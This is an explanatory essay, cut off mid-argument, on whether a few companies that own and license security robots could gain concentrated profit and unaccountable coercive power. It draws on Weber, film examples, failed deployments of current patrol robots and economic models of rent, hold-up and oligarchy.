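# Corporate Ownership of AI and Security Robots: Concentrated Profit and Unaccountable Power

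## What is the scenario, and what would have to be true for it to happen?

Some economists and writers on AI worry that a few companies could own the machines that guard people and property, and rent them to everyone else. The owners would get rich from the rent. They could also use the machines to stop, exclude and hurt people, and nobody could hold them accountable.

Imagine a city a couple of decades from now. A wheeled robot checks badges in the lobby of an office block, drones circle a housing estate at night, legged machines walk the border fence outside town, and more of them stand at the doors of the courthouse. The landlord, the residents' association, the border agency and the court all pay a monthly fee, and three companies receive nearly all of those fees. The same three companies write the software that settles whom a machine lets through, when it gives a warning and when it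 takes hold of somebody's arm. If a customer falls out with its supplier, the machines stop working. (That is a long way from the robots now on patrol, which mostly watch and report.)

In this scenario, the machines do what their owners tell them. That separates it from an AI takeover, where AI systems seize power against the wishes of all humans. It also differs from an AI-enabled coup, where a small group seizes a state using AI in place of human supporters. *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours profile for people choosing a career, describes such power grabs alongside two slower routes. In one, some actors become so wealthy that they can bypass existing institutions. In the other, most people lose the ability to understand what is happening and act on it. The robot scenario mainly follows the first of these.

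Noah Smith gave an early, blunt version of the idea in the Quartz essay *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, telling readers to fear the "Robot Lords" and not Skynet, the rogue AI of the *Terminator* films. The main academic version came about a decade later, in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* by the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025). Carvalho asks "who controls those who control the AI" and describes a path on which owners of AI and robots stop needing other people's labour and then their consent. Companies and governments could follow this path by adapting one step at a time, without anyone plotting it. Carvalho presents it as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

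### Robots, licences and accountability

A security robot is a ground robot or drone that patrols, watches, deters or uses force to protect people or property. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a robot in its glossary, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that can move about, handle things or position them. "Actuated" means it has motors or something like them, so a drone qualifies but a fixed camera with clever software doesn't.

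The same glossary defines autonomy as the ability to carry out intended tasks by sensing, without human intervention. A draft ISO revision suggests judging the degree of autonomy by the quality of the machine's decisions and by its independence. An autonomous system is a machine that carries out its task without a person directing each action. In a hybrid system, machines do part of the work, and people supervise, steer remotely or respond on site. A robot that patrols a car park by itself but calls an operator when it finds someone asleep in a doorway is part of a hybrid system. So is a fleet of two hundred robots watched by one operator, so the presence of "a human in the loop" is not much reassurance by itself.

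Licensing means letting a customer use a machine or its software on set terms while the supplier keeps ownership. Its most complete form is robots as a service, where one recurring fee covers the hardware, software, updates and monitoring. By contrast, a locksmith who has fitted a door lock has no further say in who comes in.

People and organizations are accountable when they must explain their conduct to someone who can penalize them or remove them from power. A robot company that published a careful report on every injury its machines caused would be open, but it would not be accountable if nobody could fine it, sue it or replace its directors.

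### Force on loan from the state

Private guards are already common. Explanations of why private robot guards would be a special problem usually start with the sociologist Max Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he defined the state by its means rather than its aims, as whichever body successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a territory. Weber adds that other institutions and individuals have a right to use force only as far as the state permits. For example, a store detective who holds a shoplifter until the police arrive is using force with the state's permission.

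By that standard, a company with ten thousand patrol robots, even armed ones, does not breach the state's monopoly on force if the state gave permission. But the state must also be able to withdraw that permission. Suppose the police, the prisons and the courthouse doors all run on the same company's machines. A minister who wanted to cancel the company's licence would then need the company's cooperation to enforce the cancellation. The state would still have a legal claim to the monopoly, but it would no longer be claiming it "successfully", as Weber's definition requires.

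In Weber's account, the modern state began when monarchs took the means of war, administration and finance from nobles who had held them in their own right. The robot scenario looks like a partial reversal, since private owners again hold some of those means and the state becomes their customer. The parallel is loose because a company operates under contracts and commercial law from the start, and a medieval baron mostly did not.

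Weber also says that organised rule needs both a staff that obeys and the material equipment for using force. Rulers secure the staff with pay and honour, and it stays loyal for fear of losing them. When a human guard carries a radio and a baton, the guard is the staff and the tools are the equipment. A guard robot is both, so whoever controls the equipment no longer has to win over the staff separately.

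### The five links

For the scenario to come about in full, five things have to be true.

1. Machines replace human guards, because they do the work well enough and cheaply enough that customers stop hiring people.
2. A few owners hold most of the machines, or the software that the machines cannot run without.
3. Those owners keep control of a machine after they have licensed it to somebody else.
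4. The profit flows to the owners, and not to customers through low prices or to workers through wages.
5. Courts, voters, customers and staff cannot restrain the owners.

Replacement is mostly a technical matter, but it also depends on wages, because a clumsy robot can displace an expensive guard. Continued control after licensing is partly a technical matter (who can update the machine or switch it off) and partly a matter of contract law. The concentration of ownership and the flow of profit are economic matters, but Carvalho gives reasons to expect governments to help bring them about. A government that fears falling behind a rival power may fund its leading AI companies, shield them from competition and exempt them from ordinary regulation. The absence of restraint is entirely a political matter.

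The scenario requires five conditions. If each had a 70 per cent chance of holding and they were independent, all five would hold about 17 per cent of the time. Those figures are invented, and independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. In Carvalho's account, wealth buys political influence, influence wins exemptions, and exemptions bring more wealth. If replacement and concentration stay at 70 per cent but the other three conditions rise to 90 because concentration makes them easier, the chance of all five roughly doubles, to 36 per cent. The number of conditions is therefore a weaker reason not to worry than it first appears, though it is still a reason, because a scenario with five steps usually sounds more probable than it is.

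A failed link also does different damage depending on which one it is. Take concentration, which Carvalho examines at length under the name of the "no AI moat" case. A moat is whatever protects a company from competitors, and the release in January 2025 of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and openly available Chinese model, suggested that the leading AI developers might not have one. Carvalho's conclusion is that their market power would shrink and the danger would lessen without disappearing. Profits might simply collect one level up, with the companies that build applications on top of cheap models. And the break in mutual dependence between the rich and everyone else does not require a monopoly at all. Smith's version barely has one: many wealthy enclaves, each with its own robot army. If ownership spreads, then, the result could be a crowd of small robot lords in place of three large ones, which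 is a different problem and perhaps a more violent one. (Cheap AI models also don't guarantee cheap robots. Motors, batteries and factories could give a manufacturer a moat that a software company lacks.)

The scenario fails more clearly if suppliers lose control of the robots on delivery. The manufacturer is then a prosperous arms dealer, and whoever receives the robots holds the power to coerce. If robots only partly replace people, and can watch but not detain anyone, their owners have a surveillance business and still need people for everything physical. Profit is probably the least necessary condition, because a wealthy owner can run a fleet at a loss and still command it.

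The scenario also requires that no one can restrain the company. If courts can still impose penalties that hurt, or a legislature can still take the machines away, the other four links together produce something like a very large electricity company, rich and unpopular but still subject to public authority. Most of the debate over the scenario's plausibility should therefore be about this link, which engineering forecasts help least in assessing.

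80,000 Hours ranks AI-driven concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, but says power might stay spread out by default. Commercial competition could keep capable AI available to ordinary people, or laggards could catch up with the leaders. Power is also fairly dispersed today, with no company earning as much as 1 per cent of world output.

### Profit, market power and coercive power

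People who discuss the scenario often confuse the owners' large profits, their dominance of a market, and their power to force people to do things. Each can exist without the other two, as the example of an invented town with three security businesses shows.

Harbour Patrol is an example of high profit alone. It rents out camera robots in competition with twenty similar firms. After a run of burglaries, customers want more robots than the firms have, so Harbour Patrol is making unusually high profits this year. It cannot set the price, since any customer could go elsewhere, and its robots only film and telephone the police. By next year its rivals will have bought more robots, and the high profits will be gone.

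Gridmap has market power because it sells the only navigation maps the town's robots can run on. It can raise its price, and customers have to pay. But surveying the streets costs so much that Gridmap barely breaks even, and it owns no robots.

Hilltop is a residents' cooperative that runs six armed drones at cost around one housing estate. It makes no profit and has no market power. But if one of its drones pins a delivery driver against a wall, Hilltop is plainly using coercive power over someone who never signed a contract.

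The scenario puts all three in the same hands, and its advocates need to show how one turns into another. Carvalho offers several mechanisms. Dominant AI companies can spend on lobbying and persuasion, bargain with governments that have lost income tax because fewer people work, and threaten to cut off a customer or a whole country that depends on their systems. In the extreme case, market power becomes what Carvalho calls "the power to expropriate", or to take things without paying. The threat to cut someone off needs no weapon, but it might work about as well as one against a customer whose only guards are rented machines.

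None of these conversions is automatic. Many companies have dominated markets without acquiring a private army, and the evidence that money buys political influence is much stronger than the evidence that it buys immunity for violence. The distinction also affects remedies, because breaking up Gridmap would lower the price of maps but would not help the delivery driver.

### *RoboCop* and *Elysium*

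The idea appeared in films before economists took it up. In Paul Verhoeven's *RoboCop* (1987), a near-bankrupt Detroit has handed its police department to a conglomerate, Omni Consumer Products. Kali Wallace, in Reactor's *RoboCop* (2026), reads the film as a satire of Reagan-era privatisation and quotes the executive Dick Jones boasting of the company's success in markets once thought non-profit: "Hospitals. Prisons. Space exploration." The company builds a robot, ED-209, which shoots a junior executive dead at its boardroom demonstration. It also rebuilds a murdered police officer, Alex Murphy, as the cyborg RoboCop, with a hidden rule that stops him from acting against its executives.

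Two details of the film fit the five links rather well. Jones admits that ED-209 came with a guaranteed military sale and twenty-five years of spare parts, and asks, in a line highlighted by The Take's *How Does "RoboCop" Work as Satire*, "who cares if it worked or not?", so the company's profit does not depend on whether the robot protects anyone. The hidden rule also lets the company keep control of RoboCop after delivery. It stops protecting Jones only when the company's chairman fires him, so the check on Jones comes from his employer, and the company still owns RoboCop at the end. Resistance in the film comes from what is still human in RoboCop. As Criterion's *RoboCop* observes, the company reused a brain to save money and got a memory and a conscience along with it. ED-209 has neither, so a company that wanted to avoid such resistance would order more robots like ED-209.

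Neill Blomkamp's *Elysium* (2013) moves the rich to a space station in the year 2154 and leaves everyone else on a ruined Earth. Times Higher Education's *Elysium, directed by Neill Blomkamp* notes that the hero, Max, works in a factory that makes the robots that police both places. The head of the company that built the station agrees to write a program that will install a new president, in return for lifetime defence contracts. Max's allies alter the program to make everyone on Earth a citizen. When they run it, the robot police stop in mid-arrest because they obey whatever the central computer has on file.

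Both stories assume robots that can handle any street or crowd, a single dominant supplier, and almost no courts or rival firms. Truthdig's *Forget About ‘Elysium’* asks why the society in *Elysium* still employs hundreds of people to build robots when it has already automated its police and servants. The objection has some force, because those workers could stop building the robots, so the rich still depend on human labor. Films like these can make the scenario easy to picture, but they aren't evidence that it is likely, since a scriptwriter can leave out any court or competitor that would spoil the plot.

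Both films also leave out the scenario's ordinary customers, such as a shopkeeper or the residents of a block of flats, who pay a monthly fee for a guard that somebody else owns. The big buyer in both films is the state.

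## What do security robots do today, and who owns them?

Car parks, shopping centres, warehouses and a few city governments already rent robot guards for a yearly fee. The machines roll or walk around the property, and the supplier usually keeps ownership of them. They do far less than the scenario requires. They film, send alerts and talk through a loudspeaker, but a person has to deal with any incident.

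### How a patrol robot works

The best-known model in the United States is the K5, made by the Californian company Knightscope. Landymore, writing for the online magazine Futurism, describes it as a little over five feet tall and about 400 pounds, with two wheels and no limbs. It moves at walking pace or slower.

Mapping software builds a three-dimensional picture of the site from laser readings and sets a boundary that the robot stays inside. Ultrasonic sensors detect nearby obstacles. The robot patrols within the boundary and returns to its charger without anyone steering it, so the patrol itself is autonomous in ISO's sense.

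As the robot patrols, its cameras and heat sensors record, and software checks the recordings for things like a listed licence plate or a wanted face. *What the Watchbot Sees*, an older article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how, for police customers, the software compares images with a police database of persons of interest and alerts officers to any match. The robot also logs the identifying numbers that nearby phones and laptops broadcast, which can show that the same phone has come back even if the camera missed its owner. Newer phones change this number regularly, so this method works less well than it did. The robot keeps its data for two weeks, during which the police can download it.

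After an alert, someone at the client's guard desk or in the supplier's monitoring centre opens the live video and decides whether the alert is real. That person can speak through the robot, telephone the police or send a guard. Meanwhile, the robot can only stay there and keep filming.

According to Knightscope's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US financial regulator, one subscription covers the robot, its charging equipment, data connection, maintenance, software updates and access to the monitoring software. The company lists the robots as its own assets on its balance sheet, valued at about $8.0 million. A customer who stops paying must return the robot.

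### The trial in Dublin, Ohio

Dublin, a city outside Columbus, rented a K5 for its police department and named it DubBot. The robot began patrolling the Rock Cress parking garage on 25 July 2025, according to Vugrincic (2026) in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*. The city ended the programme on 12 May 2026 and returned the robot. In nearly ten months, DubBot identified no criminal incidents, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests. Robyn Gray, a city spokeswoman, said the technology "did not fully meet our operational needs".

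Dublin originally planned for two robots over two years at $238,440, according to Guessing Headlights' *$67,548 Dublin Police Robot Sacked From Service*, an article on a motoring site that draws on Gray's account. The second robot was meant for Riverside Crossing Park, but the park lacked the infrastructure to support it and Knightscope needed more time to build it. Dublin had paid $128,080 for the first year of both robots and expects $60,532 back, which leaves a cost of $67,548. If the price divides evenly, one robot costs $64,040 a year, so Dublin will have paid slightly more than a full year's price for a robot that worked for less than ten months.

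The lack of arrests is weak evidence of whether the robot worked, because there would be no arrests if it scared off every thief or if nobody noticed it. Telling which happened would require the garage's crime figures from before, during and after the trial, and ideally those of a similar garage with no robot. Still, the city, which knew the garage and was paying for the trial, chose to end it early.

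The same police department was meanwhile expanding its use of drones. The City of Dublin's *Public Safety Technology* page describes a drone unit with five aircraft and more than 20 trained pilots, which has flown thousands of missions since 2020. In 2025 the department added drones that launch from a rooftop dock when an emergency call comes in. These drones go where someone has already reported trouble, while DubBot could only encounter trouble in its garage, which may have been quiet.

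### The Proof News count

In August 2026 Proof News, a nonprofit outlet that investigates the social effects of AI, tried to count security robot programmes across the United States by searching news articles and contacting contract holders. *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, published by 404 Media, reports at least 21 deployments since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended. Knightscope had won the most contracts and had most of the cancellations.

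San Antonio's airport tested a Knightscope robot for a month in 2024. The robot had trouble scanning badges, communicating and navigating, and it did not respond efficiently to a door alarm. The airport turned down a one-year lease at $21,000.

Other deployments ended with less clear results. New York's police used a K5 at night in the Times Square subway station. According to Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*, the trial lasted nearly six months and a spokesperson said the robot had "completed its pilot deployment". Salem, Oregon, used three robots from another company, Daxbot, to deter trespassing in a parking garage. The city stopped after three months, citing a lack of further funding. Complaints about the garage have since dropped sharply, but a police sergeant could not say whether the robots or new traffic-calming devices were responsible.

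A Daxbot guard in Tempe, Arizona, could only talk, so it could not enforce its orders. When it ordered a passer-by to leave the premises, he stayed, got the better of it and filmed the encounter. The video appeared on *America's Funniest Home Videos*.

The count has several limits, so 13 out of 21 is not a failure rate. A city's contract is a public record and makes the local news, while a warehouse can rent a robot for years without anyone writing about it. Reporters also prefer to cover robots that have accidents, such as the K5 that fell into a fountain in Washington in 2017. Knightscope (2026) says that it serves 434 clients in 42 states, but that total covers the whole company, which also sells emergency telephones and human guards. Some property owners never answered the reporters' questions. The "ended" category includes short trials that ran their full term as well as contracts that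 customers cut short.

Customers who give up a robot sometimes come back to it. 404 Media reports that New York's police gave up a robot dog in 2021 after a public outcry. Kelly (2025), in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing*, adds that the department later reinstated the programme and bought two. The 404 Media investigation is good evidence that well-publicised trials often disappoint, but it is of little use for judging the private sites where most of the business may be.

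### The companies' own figures

Suppliers report better results. Knightscope's marketing sheet, *It's All About the Results!* (2026), gives before-and-after figures from clients, including a fall from 48 crime reports to 26, or 46 per cent. Asylon, a competitor that rents out drones and robot dogs, claims that crime indices fell 13 per cent at some of its logistics customers, according to Koetsier's *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever* (2026).

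These figures could be accurate and still not show that the robots work. If a site's underlying crime rate was steady, the two periods were equally long and the reports were independent of one another, a drop from 48 to 26 would happen by luck less than one time in a hundred. But a company with hundreds of clients can expect a few such drops, and it chooses which sites to advertise. Customers also tend to rent a robot after a period of high crime, which often ends anyway. A fair test would randomly choose which of a group of similar sites get robots and compare them with the rest.

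Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Proof News that visible cameras can sometimes deter crime without the expense of a salary, but that it is unclear whether robots prevent or solve crimes better than people. He called them "security theater, more optics than results". This description may be too harsh for robots at remote fences, where the alternative is often no patrol at all, but it fits the public record on robots in city car parks fairly well.

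### What a robot costs to rent

Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary*, from a student project on Knightscope's robots, estimates that staffing one post around the clock takes four shifts of guards and costs between $220,000 and $570,000 a year. The table compares that with three robot prices. The hourly figures assume that the service runs every hour of the year, but robots also have to charge, so their actual cost per hour of service is higher.

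| Service | Price per year | Price per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knightscope robot, lease offered to San Antonio airport | $21,000 | $2.40 | 404 Media |
| Knightscope K5 in Dublin | about $64,000 | $7.31 | Vugrincic |
| Asylon drone or robot dog, with human teams | about $131,000 | $14.93 | Koetsier |
| Human guard post, day and night | $220,000 to $570,000 | $25 to $65 | Carnegie Mellon University |

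The Asylon price is an average, calculated by dividing $17 million by 26 machines and five years. It falls within the range of $100,000 to $150,000 a year that an unsigned YesPress company profile gives for Asylon's hardware, software and "the people watching the screens". Different models or terms may explain the large gap between the two Knightscope prices.

Every robot is cheaper per hour than the cheapest guard. But a robot does only part of a guard's job, so it is fairer to compare its cost with that of the guard hours it saves. At $25 an hour, a $64,000 robot pays for itself if the customer can cut about 29 per cent of the guard hours at one post. A $131,000 Asylon robot has to save about 60 per cent. A customer who adds a robot and keeps every guard spends more money for more surveillance.

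### The suppliers

Knightscope, the supplier with the fullest public accounts, lost about three dollars in 2025 for every dollar it took in. Its annual results show revenue of $11.3 million and a net loss of $33.8 million (Knightscope, 2026). The company estimates the physical security market at about $230 billion a year, roughly 20,000 times its own revenue.

Knightscope's largest recent investment was its purchase of Event Risk, a company that supplies armed and unarmed guards, for about $18.0 million on 27 February 2026. In the quarter that ended a month later, the guard business made a gross profit of $411,000 on revenue of $2.4 million, while the robots and emergency telephones made $54,000 on $3.7 million. Revenue from robot subscriptions fell over the year, and in May the company had unfilled robot orders worth only $0.6 million. In the same filing, Knightscope acknowledges "substantial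 doubt" about whether it can stay in business.

(404 Media gives the company's debt as $273 million. The filing shows debt of about $4.6 million. It also shows an accumulated deficit of $237.3 million, meaning the total of its past losses, and the article may have confused the two.)

Revenue has since jumped, mainly because of the guards, to $9.0 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $8.7 million in the third. But Knightscope lost another $11.8 million in the third quarter and had $6.8 million in cash at the end of it. It lost more in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025. In September, Knightscope (2026) announced about $27 million in renewals, bookings and client awards since May. On 2 December, Knightscope (2026) announced plans to cut its cash costs by about $24 million a year.

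Knightscope is counting on a new model, the K7, for its robot business. The K7 was still a prototype in August, when the company planned the first deployments for the last quarter of 2026. Knightscope has since begun manufacturing it. The company launched an earlier machine under the same name in 2018, so the new one may take longer than planned.

From the outside, Asylon looks healthier. In October 2026 Koetsier reported that it had signed a five-year, $17 million deal with Securitas, one of the world's largest guard companies, to put 26 robotic systems at the sites of a US critical infrastructure organisation. Asylon says its machines have completed more than 300,000 automated missions, including scheduled patrols, alarm responses and monitoring after an incident. Public money has also helped the company, with Security Systems News reporting a $12 million contract with the US Air Force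 on top of nine earlier awards worth nearly $4 million.

The Securitas deal also shows how complicated ownership can be. The customer deals with Securitas, which gets the robots from Asylon. Asylon builds its robot dogs on Spot, a four-legged machine from Boston Dynamics, in which the carmaker Hyundai holds a controlling stake. Any of these companies might end up with most of the power over the robots. Asylon's chief executive, Damon Henry, says that robot builders have the hardware while security companies know how to use it. If he is right, the scenario's "robot lords" could be today's guard companies, which already have the customers, and the robot makers could become their suppliers.

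The US Federal Communications Commission recently banned imports of foreign-made mobile robots, citing national security, and 404 Media notes that American makers could benefit. Carvalho expects this kind of protection, though so far the protected companies are mostly small.

### Police robots, drones and humanoids

The police use robots for more dangerous work than private customers do. Kelly reports that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada have Spot, a robot that can climb stairs and open doors. Roughly 2,000 Spots are in operation worldwide. In 2022, police in St. Petersburg, Florida, sent one toward a man who had crashed a car while trying to kidnap his son, so that they could see whether he was armed. In Massachusetts, Spot helped assess a chemical spill at a school, and police in Hyannis used it to corner a man who had taken his mother hostage at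 knifepoint and fired at officers. They then used tear gas and arrested him.

Spot can walk a route by itself, but in these incidents an operator steered it with a tablet and made the decisions. Ownership also differs, since the Massachusetts State Police bought its two Spots outright. They cost about $250,000 each with accessories, while the starting price is around $100,000. Boston Dynamics keeps some influence because public safety customers must explain how they will use the robot before the company ships one. The federal immigration agency ICE bought a robot from another maker for about $78,000 that can also release smoke bombs. So police already use robots when they use force, but public officers own and direct them.

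Private security drones do simpler work. Asylon's Guardian sits in a box on the customer's site, takes off for a scheduled patrol or after an alarm, films from above and returns to its box. Software called DroneIQ shows an operator Asylon's drones, robot dogs and alarms on one screen. The drones' main weakness is their short flight time. A Massachusetts trooper who works with both drones and Spot told Kelly that a drone's battery lasts 20 to 30 minutes and Spot's about an hour and a half.

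Humanoid robots have had small, mostly ceremonial roles, and none of the following examples involves restraining anyone. Dubai's police introduced one in 2017 with a chest touchscreen that people could use to report a crime or pay a traffic fine. Atlas, the Boston Dynamics humanoid, delivered the match ball to the referee at a World Cup game in July 2026. Hyundai wants humanoids mainly for its car factories, and the plan has set off rolling strikes at its plants in South Korea.

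### Why the guards came back

Knightscope and Asylon both now sell hybrid services that combine technology with people. This was a change of plan for Knightscope. Its chief executive, William Santana Li, told Proof News that "technology cannot do everything — and neither can people", and that combining the two can be powerful.

There are practical reasons for this. A robot can detect a man asleep in a stairwell, but someone has to decide whether to call an ambulance, warn him or leave him alone, and then someone has to go there. Sheila Sparks, whose family runs a guard company near Columbus, said that calming people down takes a human touch. Many customers also ask for bids that include guards, and Knightscope says in its quarterly filing that it had less access to that work before it bought Event Risk. The guards also bring in a gross profit, which the robots have barely done.

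YesPress says of Asylon's staff, "The humans never left - they moved indoors." That fairly describes guard work so far. Robots have taken over some of the walking, while people still make the judgements and handle physical contact. This matters for the scenario because the owner of a hybrid service still depends on employees who can refuse an order or quit.

The number of employees per robot could fall, however. In October Knightscope (2026) announced software, called Signals, that it says lets one analyst see, patrol and protect an entire site from anywhere. It is an advertisement, but it is aimed at the number that matters most for cost. Suppose a remote desk costs $219,000 a year to staff day and night at $25 an hour, and each robot costs $64,000. If one analyst can handle two robots, each patrol costs about $174,000 a year, not hugely less than a guard. If the same analyst can handle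 twenty, it costs about $75,000. The robots would be exactly the same in both cases, and the whole saving would come from software that raises fewer false alarms and settles more of the easy cases alone. (The customer would still need someone who can turn up in person, so the real saving would be smaller.)

### How far the market is from the scenario

Only one of the scenario's five links, continued control after licensing, is already normal business. Suppliers own the robots, update the software and take the machines back when the license ends. The other links are weak or missing. The robots replace some patrols but few guards entirely, the best-known supplier has a tiny share of the market and loses money, and dissatisfied customers can leave, as Dublin did, with a refund pending. IPVM, the trade research firm that published *The Failure of Security Robotics 1.0 Analyzed*, has called drones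 and robots promising but "far from mainstream", and sales since then give little reason to disagree.

How well these failures predict future performance depends on their causes. Some of the problems in San Antonio involved perception and communication, which better AI could plausibly fix. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, doubts that this will happen soon. She told Proof News that AI does well in narrow conditions but can perform "miserably" outside the data it learned from, and guards meet odd situations every day. Her objection is serious, but a car-park robot designed years ago is poor evidence of how well newer AI models can handle unfamiliar situations.

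Better AI will not fix the robots' physical limits. Even with perfect judgement, a K5, which is a 400-pound robot with cameras and two wheels, could not climb a stair or hold a door. To replace a guard completely, a robot would also need a body that can handle a struggling person without injuring them and run for a whole shift, and it would have to cost less than the guard. Spot's legs solve part of that problem, but it costs more and runs for only about ninety minutes at a time.

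## How would owning the robots concentrate profit?

If engineers get past those limits and build a robot that does everything a guard does for less money, the savings could go to the robot's owner, the customer or, if shops and landlords pass them on, the public. Who gets them depends mostly on whether the owner has competitors.

Economists would call most of the owner's possible windfall economic rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep a good or service supplied. This is different from the monthly fee for renting a robot. If a man would keep his town-centre car park open for $100,000 a year, but earns $300,000 because the council won't allow a second one, the extra $200,000 is economic rent.

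### One guard post at two prices

A post staffed day and night takes up 8,760 hours a year. Suppose human guards cost the customer $30 an hour, and a machine that could do the whole job, which no robot can today, costs $5 an hour to run, including power, repairs and wear. A sole licensor might charge $25 an hour, just enough below the guards' price to win the contract. If several suppliers competed, the price might fall to $6. The dollar figures are invented.

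| Per year | Human guards | Sole licensor at $25 | Competing suppliers at $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $262,800 | $219,000 | $52,560 |
| Machine costs | none | $43,800 | $43,800 |
| Supplier earns above cost | not estimated | $175,200 | $8,760 |
| Customer saves | nothing | $43,800 | $210,240 |

Who gains from automation depends partly on whether suppliers compete. In both robot columns, the guards lose their jobs to the same machine, which frees up $219,000 a year. The sole licensor keeps 80 per cent of that, while the competing suppliers keep 4 per cent. Even the 4 per cent may not be economic rent, since whoever paid for the machine will want some return on the money.

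Competition doesn't necessarily spread the gain widely, though, because guard companies' customers are largely the owners of offices, shops and warehouses. A landlord who saves $210,240 on guards may or may not cut the tenants' service charge.

The price of human guards also limits what a sole licensor can charge, and that limit could fall or rise. If thousands of displaced guards look for work, their wages may fall, and the licensor then has to lower its price too. If guard companies close and nobody trains new guards, a customer may eventually be unable to hire a night shift at a reasonable price, and the licensor can then charge more than $30.

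### What could keep competitors out

A supplier can only keep charging $25 if something stops a rival from offering $20. One obstacle is the cost of development. Suppose it takes $2 billion to design a robot guard that customers and insurers trust, and the design lasts five years. A company with 200,000 posts has to recover about 23 cents an hour from each, while one with 10,000 posts has to recover $4.57, nearly as much as the machine costs to run. At a price of $6, a supplier would need about 46,000 posts just to recover the $2 billion. That market has room for a few large suppliers but not many small ones, unless somebody else pays for much of the development.

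Data from the fleet could widen the gap. When one robot meets an unusual situation, the supplier can use the recording to improve all the others. Carvalho expects privately held data of this kind to become more valuable, gives the recordings from Tesla's cars as an example, and thinks humanoid robots will eventually supply detailed data about the physical world. The size of the advantage depends on how quickly new recordings stop being useful. The ten-thousandth recording of an empty corridor adds almost nothing, but attacks and fires are rare, so a small fleet may hardly ever record one.

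Customers also face switching costs. A new supplier has to map the building, connect its robots to the doors and alarms, and retrain the staff. If that costs $40,000, spread over a five-year contract, the current supplier can charge about $6.91 an hour against a rival's $6 before the customer would save money by switching. This premium is modest on one post, but it grows if the customer's insurance, access badges and incident records all run on the supplier's software.

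Patents probably matter less. They last about twenty years, but they cover particular inventions, and a rival can often find another way to build a gripper or a charging dock.

A government can limit competition more than any patent can. Carvalho gives three reasons why the United States might restrict competition among AI developers: competition reduces the profits that pay for investment, it tempts companies to neglect safety, and it can spread money over many adequate models when the government wants one that beats China's. Carvalho sees an early sign of such restriction in Stargate, the $500 billion joint venture for AI infrastructure announced at the White House in January 2025. These reasons apply much more to frontier AI than to robots that patrol car parks. A government has no obvious need for the world's most capable patrol robot, although it might want the most capable armed robots.

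### Carvalho's "AI black hole"

Carvalho fears that if the barriers around the leading AI companies hold, an "AI black hole" will swallow a large part of the world economy. In this scenario, governments first fund the companies and exempt them from rules on land, energy, data and copyright. The state also guards the companies' secrets and comes to depend on them for defence. The companies end up in a separate, lightly regulated part of the economy, from which they can expand.

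One way is vertical integration, in which a company buys its suppliers and business customers. Government backing lets an AI company raise money more cheaply than other bidders, and the firms it buys benefit from lighter regulation. Carvalho's examples include Amazon's purchase of a $650 million nuclear-powered data centre and Microsoft's agreement to buy fusion power from a company that has not yet produced any. A robot licensor might buy a battery maker, a mapping company and the firm that sends people to respond to alarms. Its rivals would then have to buy their batteries from a competitor.

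The other is hold-up, which means raising the price once a customer depends on the supplier. For example, a shopping centre dismisses its guards because robots cost $6 an hour. A year later the supplier asks for $20. Going back to guards would cost $30 an hour and take months, so the centre pays, and the supplier's income above cost rises from $8,760 a year to $131,400. Carvalho expects AI companies to do this first to businesses built on repetitive office work, such as accounting and customer support, and says better robots would let them do the same to industries that rely on physical labour.

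Hold-up doesn't work if another supplier still offers $6 and switching is cheap. Carvalho's version therefore depends on the leading companies acting together, which would be easier if the government had limited their number and relaxed competition law. Customers can also protect themselves by negotiating a fixed price. Economists have written about hold-up for half a century, and any competent lawyer knows to ask for one. An airport would probably do so, keep a second supplier and retain a few guards. The owner of a corner shop would more likely accept the standard terms without reading them.

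Carvalho offers a chain of plausible steps and some examples, but doesn't estimate how much of the economy such companies would absorb. The examples could also have a more ordinary explanation, since a company that runs data centres needs a lot of electricity and has good reason to buy it in advance.

The guard business has become more concentrated even without robots. In 2016 two American companies merged to form Allied Universal, the largest guard company in the world and the third-largest employer in the United States. Arnold (2025), in *The Labor-Market Impacts of a Major Merger*, found that wages rose in the counties most exposed to the merger, compared with less exposed ones. That is not what one would expect if a dominant employer had simply held down pay. But the finding offers limited reassurance about robots, because a company that licenses them doesn't have to attract guards.

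### Owners who need consumers

A company without competitors still needs customers with money. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) examines whether that need would restrain the owners of AI. It uses a mathematical model of an economy under the political control of a few owners, whom Saint-Paul calls oligarchs.

In the model, goods are ranked from the most basic to the most luxurious. People buy one of each, starting with the most basic, until their money runs out. Anyone can make any good by an old method, but for each good one oligarch owns a cheaper modern method. The modern method requires a fixed team of skilled staff, so it is profitable only if enough people buy the product. The oligarch charges exactly what the old method would cost, much as the sole licensor charges nearly the price of human guards, so customers save nothing.

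AI then replaces the skilled staff. Each oligarch welcomes this because it removes much of the payroll. But the skilled staff were also the middle class, who bought the goods further up the list. Once every company has replaced them, all workers earn the same unskilled wage, and the makers of luxuries have lost their market.

The state could tax profits and pay everyone an equal sum, a universal basic income. To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose each worker earns 100, and each good sells for 10 and costs 4 to make by the modern method. Without a tax, a worker buys ten goods and the oligarchs together make a profit of 60 per worker. Whoever makes the fourteenth good sells nothing. If the state taxes profits at 50 per cent and gives workers the proceeds, a worker's income rises to about 143, which buys fourteen goods. The maker of the fourteenth good now makes sales, but the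 oligarchs' combined profit after tax falls to about 43 per worker, because some of the money they pay in tax covers the cost of making the extra goods and never returns to them as profit.

In general, if workers earn *l*, the old method costs *c*<sub>O</sub> per unit, the modern one costs *c*<sub>N</sub> and the tax rate is *t*, the number of goods that workers can afford is

*l* / (*c*<sub>O</sub>(1 − *t*) + *c*<sub>N</sub>*t*).

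A higher tax makes the denominator of this fraction smaller, so workers can buy more kinds of goods. Each oligarch's profit per sale is (1 − *t*)(*c*<sub>O</sub> − *c*<sub>N</sub>), which falls as the tax rises. An oligarch therefore wants the lowest tax at which ordinary people can still afford the product, which is zero for a bread maker.

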